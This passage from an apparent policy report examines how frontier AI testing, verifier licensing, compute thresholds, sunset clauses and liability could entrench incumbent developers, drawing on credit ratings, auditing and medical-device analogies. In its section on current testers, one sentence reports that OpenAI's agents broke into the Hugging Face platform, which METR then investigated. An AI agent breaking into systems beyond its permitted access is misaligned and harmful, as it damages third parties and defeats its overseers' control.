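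Those majorities are not enough to create a powerful regulator against the president's wishes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes but not enough votes to override a veto, unless the bill were weaker or another alarming incident changed minds.

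He sees more promise in laws that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the yearly defence bill. Congress could use one to fund the federal testing centre properly. The centre would still have no power to block a release, but with more staff it could write and run its own tests instead of relying on the developers for them.

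## Can the testers and auditors become a closed market?

Most plans for testing frontier models give at least some of the work to private organisations. Governments have few people who can do it, and a new testing method can become outdated before an agency has finished consulting on it. Outsiders can also learn little on their own. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) points out that a researcher can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI models and keep the details as trade secrets, and university laboratories can't reproduce them.

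Independent verifiers, organisations that test models or audit developers against a standard, can supply the missing expertise. But if the law requires a verifier's report, a developer that can't find a verifier can't comply, however safe its model is.

### Regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, calls her solution regulatory markets. She developed it with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. The government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, and each company must hire one but may choose which. A regulator that finds a cheaper way to meet the target wins customers, so it has a reason to invest in better methods. If its customers miss the target, the government takes away its licence.

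Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield's scheme works only if regulators fear losing their licence more than they fear losing customers. That is plausible for cars, because there are enough accidents to show which regulator is doing badly. Catastrophes are much rarer. Suppose each of a lenient regulator's customers has a 1% chance of causing one in a year, ten times the chance for a careful regulator's customers. If the lenient regulator oversees five developers for five years, there is a 78% chance that none of them causes a catastrophe. The government would have to judge regulators by their methods and their customers' near misses, which takes much of the expertise it was trying to hire.

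The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), when he was a fellow at Fathom, which promotes independent verification. A developer could choose to be checked by a private body against a heightened standard of care. In return, it would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. The government could authorise any number of these bodies, which would compete on cost and technical standards. Ball wanted them to examine whole companies instead of single models, because developers update their models almost weekly. The bodies could also pass safety information between competing developers that might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

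A shortage of private bodies would do less damage under Ball's plan than under Hadfield's, because a startup that couldn't find one could still release its model, though it would have to compete without the legal protection its rivals had. But developers would be more tempted to choose a lenient certifier, since that would mean both less work and fewer lawsuits. Ball recognised the risk of a race to the bottom and included safeguards against it.

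### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its benchmarks, how it would get a developer to fix problems, how it would keep its methods up to date, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Verifiers could therefore use different methods, as Hadfield wants, but the Under Secretary would have to approve each method.

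The U.S. House of Representatives bill leaves most of the rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. Verifiers would have to report their sources of funding and check the independence of their own staff and leaders. The leader of each assessment would certify that the verifier had no conflicts. The bill is more specific about the ordinary auditors that companies in the tier below must hire every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. It would be sensible to apply the same bans to verifiers, who have the more important job.

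The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was misleading, it seriously departed from the plan, it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. The verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing, but it may also lead them to recommend every fix they can think of, including ones that aren't useful.

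The bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim or the victim's family can prove that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without that protection, a small verifier might never find insurance, because a catastrophe under the bill can involve more than $1 billion in damage. But the protection also means that the threat of losing their licence would be nearly the only thing keeping verifiers honest.

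The largest developers wouldn't need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement", a delay meant to allow for shortages. However, the year would begin for all of them once a single verifier was licensed, even if it had room for only one customer. A company that reached the top tier later would get only 90 days to hire a verifier, even if every one was fully booked, and could then face daily fines. A challenger in the tier below should find it easier to hire its auditor in time, because the auditor wouldn't need a licence, only proven competence and experience of working with experts in frontier AI safety.

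The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers had licences, whether they could meet demand and what kept new ones out. It would also examine their independence from the AI industry and recommend changes. The first report would be due a year after the law passed. Since the licensing rules could take half that time, the GAO might find few verifiers to study.

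Fathom says the bill would build "a competitive market of independent verifiers", but a market with about five customers may not support much competition. The earlier compliance estimate assumed that the five largest developers would each pay $10 million a year in outside fees, or $50 million in total. If a competent verifier needs 50 specialists at $500,000 each, it costs $25 million a year to run, so the market can support two. Each verifier would get 40% of its income from a single customer, which could put it under strong pressure to be lenient. With so few verifiers, a newcomer could also be unable to find one.

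### California starts with volunteers

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organisations. Developers don't have to hire one. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these verifiers may accept payment from the developers they assess, but the amount can't depend on the outcome. The agency must consider conflicts of interest, dishonesty and lapses in cybersecurity when it writes its procedures for removing a verifier. Unlike the federal bill, the law doesn't list the failure of a model the verifier had approved as one of these factors.

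The law also offers developers much less than Ball's plan would. An earlier version would have given them civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under the law as signed, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. This removes most of the reward for finding a lenient verifier and much of the reason to hire any verifier.

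A companion law, AB 1405, is stricter about who can sell audits. From 2029, anyone conducting an audit needed for compliance with California's AI laws must first register with the state. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that an auditor can't assign people to work they were responsible for at the developer within the past 12 months. A permanent ban would disqualify many of the people who know how to test frontier models. Licensed accountants automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting rules, which gives established accounting firms a small advantage over new AI specialists.

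In November 2026, experts advising Newsom, including Hadfield, recommended going much further. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a plan to require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The experts also want to license verifiers and put a surcharge on their fees to fund a public computing service, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Cheap public computing could help newcomers, but the surcharge would make compulsory verification more expensive. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act first, California could probably keep SB 813, which puts no duties on developers, but it probably couldn't make verification compulsory.

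### Credit ratings

Regulators have created this kind of market before. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to let brokers hold less capital against bonds that had good ratings from a "nationally recognized" agency. It recognised Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. The SEC never adopted formal criteria and mainly considered whether investors already relied on an agency's ratings. A newcomer therefore needed customers to get recognition, but couldn't attract many of those customers without it. The SEC had recognised four more agencies by the early 1990s, but mergers reduced the total to three again by the end of 2000.

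Congress opened up the system in 2006 with a law that set published criteria and gave the SEC 90 days to approve an application or begin proceedings to refuse it. Two years later there were ten recognised agencies. Yet the original three still had about 95% of outstanding ratings in the early 2020s, because investors were used to them and many investment funds' rules referred to them by name. Newer agencies such as Kroll did better in some markets for newly issued securities backed by mortgages and other loans. A fair application process was not enough to dislodge firms that the system had favoured for three decades, which is a reason for an AI regulator to license several verifiers at the start.

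The dominant agencies were also lenient. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis a bank selling mortgage securities could shop around for the best rating. The official inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

More competition among rating agencies didn't necessarily help. Economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch took business from its two larger rivals, the ratings those rivals issued rose and became worse at predicting default. But Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips found the opposite when Standard & Poor's began to compete with A.M. Best in rating insurance companies. Standard & Poor's applied stricter standards for an equivalent rating, and the stronger insurers went to it to prove that they were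 better than others with the same rating from Best.

The two results may differ because the customers wanted different things. A bank that needs a top rating to sell a security has little use for a tough examiner, while a financially sound insurer may benefit from one. An AI startup trying to win over a cautious hospital might likewise pay for a demanding test. A leading developer that needs a report only to satisfy the law is more likely to look for an easy test.

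CalMatters reports that the California experts also suggested having the state assign verifiers instead of letting developers choose them. In 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a similar system for rating complex securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and the SEC never set the system up. Assignment would stop verifiers from winning customers by being lenient. It could also help a new developer, because the state could assign it a verifier that might otherwise prefer a richer customer. But a verifier with better methods wouldn't get more work unless officials could recognise the improvement, and they might give every job to the firms they already knew.

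### The big four auditors

American company auditing was already concentrated before Congress tightened the rules. Mergers reduced the eight large international accounting firms of the 1980s to five by 1998. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, leaving Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed that July, created a board to register and inspect auditors and banned them from selling many consulting services to companies they audit.

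The GAO found that in 2006 the big four audited 98% of American public companies with revenue above $1 billion. Among companies with revenue below $100 million, their share had fallen from 44% to 22% in four years. Smaller auditors could take over the smaller clients but couldn't easily audit a global bank. If AI follows this pattern, developers in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier will have a reasonable choice of auditors, but those in the top tier will have very little.

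Independence rules can reduce the choice further. A company that wants to replace one of the Big Four may already use two of the others as consultants, which leaves only one candidate unless it cancels a contract. The rules have a good purpose, but they work best when there are many firms to choose from.

Having so few firms also makes it hard for the government to close one down. In 2005, KPMG admitted helping clients evade billions of dollars in tax. The Justice Department settled for $456 million and postponed the prosecution instead of risking the firm's collapse, which would have left three large auditors. An AI regulator with two licensed verifiers would have the same problem. Revoking one licence would leave the other verifier with a monopoly and possibly too few staff to take on the extra customers.

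Small companies also pay more for audits relative to their size. The GAO reported in 2006 that the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. A general rise in fees would therefore hurt the smallest companies most. The gap doesn't show that concentration raised fees, because much of the cost of an audit is fixed.

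Sarbanes-Oxley's most useful lesson for AI is that somebody should check the auditors' work. The board's inspectors re-examine a selection of audits each year. In 2023 they found serious deficiencies in 46% of these audits, and in 26% of those by the Big Four firms. Inspectors choose many audits that look risky, so a typical audit is probably better. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to check an earlier one, but it doesn't require regular inspections. Regular inspections would catch a lenient verifier sooner than waiting for a model it assessed to cause harm.

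### Europe's queue for medical devices

Europe's medical device system has suffered both from lenient certifiers and from a shortage of them. Manufacturers of riskier devices must get a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a national government has authorised to check products. They can choose one in any EU country. In 2012, journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a company selling an artificial hip with dangerous flaws, and found a notified body willing to approve it. Two years earlier, French inspectors had discovered that the manufacturer PIP was filling breast implants with industrial silicone, even though a notified body had certified its quality system.

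The EU adopted much stricter rules for medical devices in 2017 and made every notified body apply again. About 80 had operated under the old rules, but only 20 had qualified by the time the new rules took effect in May 2021. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. Many manufacturers waited more than a year. The European Commission feared that hospitals would run out of essential devices, so in 2023 the EU extended the 2024 deadline for older products to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk.

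The extension applied to devices already on the market. A company with a new device still had to wait for a notified body before it could sell it. The shortage of testers thus led the EU to give incumbents more time while newcomers kept waiting. A government would face similar pressure if AI verifiers ran short, because withdrawing a model that millions of people use would cause far more complaints than delaying one that nobody has tried. The EU might have avoided much of this by approving enough notified bodies before it made the stricter certificates compulsory.

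### Who can test a frontier model today?

Only a few organisations outside the developers have much experience of testing frontier models. Government institutes in Britain and the United States do some of this work. METR and Apollo Research specialise in testing for dangerous or deceptive behaviour. Irregular, a security company that tests models against cyberattacks, raised $80 million in 2025. Large accounting and consulting firms have far more staff, but most of them have never examined a frontier model.

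METR depends on donations, including $17 million pledged in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a charitable funding programme. AI companies also give it free access to their models, which can be worth a lot. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. For the analysis, it used a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. A small developer might not have a model good enough for such an investigation, so its evaluator would have to buy access from one of the developer's competitors.

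Free access also gives evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with developers. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs would keep working with them. A legal right of access, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would ease that pressure, but some would remain as long as the developer could replace its verifier.

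Demand for audits is about to grow because Illinois will require them yearly from 2028, whether or not Congress acts. Higher fees would attract more verifiers. The reported $1 billion contract between Anthropic and Accenture is worth $200 million a year, 20 times the fee assumed above. If the other leading developers paid as much, the market could easily support several competing verifiers. But a challenger spending $333 million a year on AI couldn't outbid the leaders for the same specialists, and might not find an auditor within its 90 days.

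Congress could protect such a company by pausing the deadline if the company had asked every suitable auditor and none was available. Its models would go without an outside check during the pause, unless the government's own testing centre had enough staff to check them.

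## Why are such rules hard to correct, and do expiry dates help?

Congress could fix a shortage of auditors by amending the law, but a rule gets harder to correct once people's investments depend on it, as happened with New York's taxis. In 1937 the city limited their number and issued permits, called medallions, for $10 each. By 2014 a medallion cost more than $1 million because it gave its owner a share of a protected market. Early buyers made large profits when they sold. A driver who borrowed $1 million to buy one in 2014 could expect only an ordinary return, since the price already reflected the extra fares, but abolishing the limit would have ruined him.

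The economist Gordon Tullock named this problem in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), which explains that a government programme enriches the people already in an industry when the programme begins. The value of the protection then gets built into prices, so people in the industry end up doing no better than normal, but ending the programme would still impose large losses on them. In *Transitional Gains and Transfers* (1986), Tullock applied the idea to South Carolina's state university. Its first students gained because degrees were scarce. Later students gained little, but those enrolled at any given time would still have lost if the university had closed.

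Suppose a licence to train frontier models lets a developer earn an extra $50 million a year. Investors who want a 10% return will therefore pay $500 million more for the company. If the founders sell, they keep the $500 million, and the new shareholders earn only their 10%. Repeal would cost those shareholders $500 million, so they would fight it as hard as the founders would have. The AI laws now in force protect developers too little to add much to a share price, so resistance to repeal would be a much bigger problem with a restrictive licence.

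Companies may also defend a rule because they have already paid to comply with it. In the earlier example, each of the three incumbents had spent 60 on compliance. Repeal wouldn't return that money, but it would let in two more firms and cut each incumbent's earnings from 225 to 100. American power companies fought a 2012 limit on mercury pollution, but when the Trump administration considered undoing it in 2018, their trade association asked to keep it because the industry had already spent more than $18 billion on compliance. The companies may have wanted protection from newcomers, but many utilities also recover such spending from their customers, and repeal could have put that in doubt.

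### Cautious officials and slow procedures

Regulators have their own reasons to keep a strict rule. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey of the FDA refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. An official who approves a dangerous drug may lose her career, but if she delays a good one, the patients who needed it may never know it existed. An AI regulator would likewise take the blame for a model that helped someone make a virus, while few people would notice a startup that gave up before training anything.

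The incentive can change when people know what they are missing. AIDS patients knew this, and after they protested outside the FDA in 1988, the agency gave them faster access to experimental drugs. Investors and politicians also complain loudly about AI products that regulation might prevent, often warning that China will build them first. An AI regulator may therefore feel more pressure to relax its rules than a drug regulator usually does.

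Even when an American agency wants to change a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and then issue a final rule. In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that this process had "ossified", meaning that courts, Congress and the White House had added so many demands that agencies delayed or abandoned useful rules. Judges also expect an agency to justify changing its past decisions, including repealing a rule. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, because the agency hadn't adequately explained the repeal.

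*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) checked McGarity's claim against rules that the Interior Department proposed between 1950 and 1990. Before 1976, the department finished about 80% of them within 200 days, compared with about 40% afterwards. In the later period, it took roughly two years to finish 90%. The share of proposals it completed barely changed, however, falling from 89% to 88%. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for serious or widespread ossification was mixed at best. Their earlier study of federal agencies from 1983 to 2006, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), had also largely contradicted the thesis.

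The Interior Department study couldn't count rules that officials never proposed because they expected a fight, and it left out the time before the department published a proposal. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a reply published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, argues that experts on many agencies consider ossification a serious problem. The rules most like those for AI may also take longer than the average. From 1974 to 1990, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished fewer than 60% of its endangered species rules within a year, compared with nearly all its other rules. Endangered species rules often involve difficult science and political disputes. A year would be quick for a contested rule, but AI can change a great deal in that time.

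### How a threshold goes out of date

Better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for language models halves about every eight months, or falls nearly threefold each year. Suppose a law applies to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the amount a dangerous capability requires when the law passes. At that rate, the capability would require about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations two years later, so a developer could reach it with about a ninth of the computation that would bring it under the law.

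The table assumes that a company can afford a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations when the law passes and that its training budget then grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, the rate at which Cottier and colleagues found training costs had grown. It leaves out any fall in chip prices.

| Years after the law passes | Computation needed for the same capability | The company's largest training run |
|---|---|---|
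| 0 | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |

The company reaches the dangerous capability during the first year but doesn't cross the legal threshold until the second. By then it may still be far behind the leaders, whose budgets have grown too. The threshold has to fall if legislators want to cover every model with the dangerous capability, but rise if they want to cover only the leading developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could raise the threshold but not lower it.

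The efficiency estimate is uncertain. Ho's team gave a range of five to 14 months for each halving, so after two years the capability could need between about 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Its data ended in 2023. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the improvement appears only in very large training runs, so small developers may have benefited less. But developers now also improve models by letting them reason for longer before they answer, which a threshold based on training computation doesn't measure.

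The American figure of 10²⁶ operations comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws still use the figure. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a capability that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ by October 2026, below even the European threshold.

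### How AI rules have changed so far

Legislators have nevertheless revised AI rules quickly, mostly to make them weaker. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The new law dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, and it lowered the penalties. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of a model's training computation for a first violation that caused harm, or about $14 million for the $139 million training run described earlier. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous, yet SB 53 kept the same computing threshold.

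Startups, investors and some academics had campaigned against SB 1047, as had large developers, so the change wasn't simply a concession to the leading companies. California may tighten its rules again by adopting the compulsory testing that Newsom's advisers recommended.

Colorado weakened its AI Act before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the law "with reservations" in May 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Within weeks, he, the attorney general and the law's main sponsor promised to revise it. In August 2025 he called a special session, where more than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence the main replacement bill. A deal collapsed over how developers and their customers should share liability, and legislators only postponed the law from February to June 2026.

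Simon, in *Colorado’s AI Act*, took this outcome as proof of the law's resilience and called the law "remarkably difficult to undo". The legislature replaced it the following May. The new bill passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, less than two weeks after its introduction, according to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). The bill removed the duty to assess AI systems for discrimination. From January 2027, companies must instead tell people when AI influences important decisions about them, such as hiring, and let them ask for a human review.

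The technology industry had asked for changes from the start, but labour and consumer groups joined the final negotiations and praised the new bill as a first step. Its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). Legislators were also under legal pressure, because Elon Musk's xAI had sued over the original law in April and the US Justice Department had joined the case. According to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026), Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law while xAI prepared its challenge. The court hadn't ruled on whether the law was constitutional.

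The European Union delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside products such as lifts and toys to August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the EU separated these changes from a larger package so they could pass before the original deadline. They took effect six days before that deadline. The duties for the most capable general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

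The European Commission explained the delay by saying that companies didn't yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. Joerg Heidrich, a technology lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought the original date was practically impossible to meet. But there was also heavy lobbying. The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions* reports pressure from the United States and public warnings about overregulation from companies including Airbus, Siemens and Mistral. Mistral is a challenger to the leading AI developers, and Airbus and Siemens mainly use AI in other products, so the leading developers weren't the only ones that wanted relief. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) cites an analysis by two campaign groups that found 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with businesses and 16%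 with non-governmental organisations.

The delay may protect some incumbents more than the original timetable would have. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on sale when the rules take effect, unless the maker changes them significantly. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that recruitment software launched before December 2027 might stay outside it indefinitely. A competitor that launches after the rules take effect must comply from the start. The delay gives existing suppliers 16 more months to qualify for this advantage. Suppliers that update their software often will find the exemption less useful.

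Some critics think the EU should have relaxed the rules themselves, not only the timetable. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly postpone deadlines and leave excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. A company that expects a rule to be just as badly designed in 2027 gains little from the delay, and may put off hiring compliance staff in case legislators change the rule again.

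So far, AI rules have been easier to loosen than theories of entrenchment suggest. But legislators changed SB 1047, Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk rules before developers had to obey them. Few companies had paid to comply, and nobody had bought a company for the protection these rules gave it, so Tullock's trap has hardly had time to form. Established rules may prove harder to remove. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, even though technology companies had lobbied for a national one.

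### Waiting can entrench companies too

Leaving an industry unregulated can also make it hard to change later. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. When a technology is new, governments could easily control it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it may be too widespread and its makers too powerful to control. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo made a similar complaint about AI in September 2026, saying that Congress was waiting for documented harm before acting, as it had with social media.

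New York's taxis illustrate the same problem. Uber avoided the medallion limit by using a different kind of licence. When the mayor proposed limiting the growth of such services in 2015, Uber organised its customers against the plan and he dropped it. The city stopped issuing most new licences in 2018, after the number of for-hire vehicles had grown from about 63,000 to more than 100,000. Uber and Lyft still had most of their drivers, but a new competitor would have had trouble finding cars.

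As hospitals, banks and government offices come to rely on AI companies' models, those companies could gain the same kind of power. A regulator would then find it hard to order a leading developer to stop, even with good evidence of danger. But waiting also lets governments learn what to require, as the EU's missing standards show. Giving a rule an expiry date is one way to act early without locking in a poor rule.

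### What expiry dates have done

Colorado was the first American state to try sunset laws on a large scale. From 1976 it set dates on which regulatory agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them. About 35 other states followed within a few years, but about a dozen had repealed or suspended their laws by 1990. Reviews took a lot of work, and agencies usually survived them. Texas kept its system and says it has abolished about 40 agencies outright since 1977, so a sunset clause can remove an institution if the legislature puts enough work into the review.

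A sunset clause can also end a useful rule by accident. From 2007 the US government required thousands of high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew the programme in July 2023, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, so it expired. Two years later Congress still hadn't restored it. When Congress is deadlocked, as it often is, a permanent law stays in force but one with a sunset clause can expire.

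Suppose there is a 20% chance at each renewal that Congress lets a good AI law lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. If the law must be renewed every three years, it has a 41% chance of lasting past its twelfth year, because it must survive four renewals. If it must be renewed every six years, it must survive only two and has a 64% chance. A shorter term would let legislators correct mistakes sooner but put the law at risk more often.

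A renewal deadline helps most when legislators have learned something new. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the others, which the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, came up for renewal again in 2015. By then Edward Snowden had revealed the programme, and Congress ended bulk collection. Legislators renewing an AI law will have little new information unless the law makes developers report incidents and test results.

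Renewals also give established companies repeated chances to bargain. Drug companies pay fees that fund much of the FDA's work on new medicines, and Congress must renew the agency's authority to charge them every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. These negotiations have helped to speed up reviews, but a company founded between renewals has no part in them. If an AI agency depended on developers' fees in this way, the largest developers would be in a strong bargaining position whenever its funding was about to expire.

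### Reviews and adjustable thresholds

A scheduled review is safer than an expiry date because the rule stays in force if nobody acts, but officials may treat the review as a formality. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2007 that mandatory reviews by American agencies usually led to no change. Voluntary reviews were more likely to change a rule, presumably because officials already suspected a problem. On the day he signed the new AI law, Polis also signed a law requiring Colorado's agencies to review their rules every five years, according to CBS News. Five years is far too long for a computing threshold, because if the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of 243 in that time.

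A regulator can change a threshold faster than a legislature can, if the law allows it. In the 1990s, the United States restricted computer exports according to how many calculations the machines could do per second. In 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling computers above a set speed to certain countries, and it made the president wait 180 days before raising that limit. Ordinary computers soon reached the limit, and Apple advertised its 1999 desktop as a supercomputer that the government classed as a weapon. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in 2000.

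Corrections can also loosen a rule too much. In 2010 Congress applied stricter rules to American banks with more than $50 billion in assets. Many people, including some regulators, thought the threshold was too low, and banks lobbied to raise it. Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018, but let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for some banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked for a higher threshold, failed in 2023 with $209 billion in assets. Poor management and weak supervision contributed too, but the Federal Reserve said in its own review that the looser approach had made effective supervision harder.

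SB 1047 would have let a California agency change the computing threshold from 2027. Under SB 53, the state's technology department instead recommends changes each year, and the legislature must pass a law to adopt them. The European Commission's power to raise or lower its threshold is better suited to a number that goes out of date this quickly, provided the Commission must publish its reasons. A newcomer would still need time to comply after a threshold was lowered, because the change could otherwise take effect halfway through a training run.

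### A three-year limit on preemption

The three-year preemption provision in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have blocked state laws on how developers build AI models. Saxena reports that it would have blocked a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content, but left state rules on how people use AI in place. Trahan's office said separately that the state frontier safety laws would be "federalized". Congress would need to specify whether those laws would also take effect again after three years.

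The limit should reassure the states, since they would get their power back if Congress did nothing, but Congress has made similar temporary restrictions permanent before. In 1998 it banned new state taxes on internet access for three years. It renewed the ban several times, once after letting it lapse for about a year, and made it permanent in 2016. A 1996 law stopped the states from regulating parts of the credit-reporting business until 2004. Congress made that restriction permanent weeks before it was due to expire, though it also gave consumers free yearly credit reports.

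Companies that have spent three years building products and compliance systems around a single national rule will have a strong interest in keeping it. The states may also have lost the staff who understood their old laws. If Congress wants the expiry date to give the states bargaining power, it could allow renewal only after the Government Accountability Office has reported on whether the federal safety rules are working. A later Congress could repeal that condition, but it would have to do so openly.

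## Can other rules give the same safety with less protection for incumbents?

An expiry date limits how long a bad rule lasts, but legislators could also start with a rule that protects established developers less. Instead of making newcomers wait for a licence, they could make developers pay for the harm they cause, require them to publish what they know about their models, regulate the people who use AI, or regulate only the biggest companies.

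### Paying for harm afterwards

American tort law, under which people sue over injuries, already applies to AI developers. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine researchers at an AI company asking a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test and damages millions of machines. Under the usual standard, negligence, the company would have to pay only if it hadn't taken reasonable care, whereas strict liability would make it pay however careful it had been. Courts apply strict liability to a few activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and are reluctant to add to the list. A legislature could add AI, as lawmakers did with early aviation, according to DT Next's *Product liability*.

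Liability is good for competition because a startup owes damages only if its model injures someone, and it doesn't have to wait for official approval before it launches. Some people want liability to replace regulation altogether. In an interview that David Sacks shared in September 2026, the investor Joe Lonsdale called for holding AI companies liable and attacked regulation. Marcus (2026) criticises the interview in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*.

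There are good reasons to trust courts more than inspectors. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that an approval system needs officials who can tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and experts disagree widely about the risks of AI. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so auditors may not do much better. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that companies may find it harder to influence many courts in different states than one central agency.

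Small companies can't pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of being sued gives them less reason to prevent one. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and a $20 million precaution would remove the danger. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so the precaution is worth buying. A developer worth $500 billion would buy it, because a court could make it pay the full $10 billion. A startup with $300 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $3 million a year and it saves money by skipping the precaution.

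The government could require every developer to carry insurance. A fair premium for the startup would be $100 million a year unless it could convince the insurer that it had taken the precaution. The $500 billion developer could cover its own losses. The insurer would need people who could test models, and a startup that couldn't get a policy couldn't operate, so compulsory insurance would work much like a licence from a private company.

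*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, that would enforce standards and review incidents. Developers would have good reason to monitor one another because they would share the cost of claims. But if membership were compulsory and the leading developers controlled admission, they could decide who was allowed to compete with them.

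Even the leading AI developers could not pay for the worst catastrophes. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, about 17 times Anthropic's valuation in May 2026. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that the law limits shareholders' losses on the assumption that someone can compensate the victims. Since nobody could compensate them after an existential catastrophe, it calls for licensing as well as liability.

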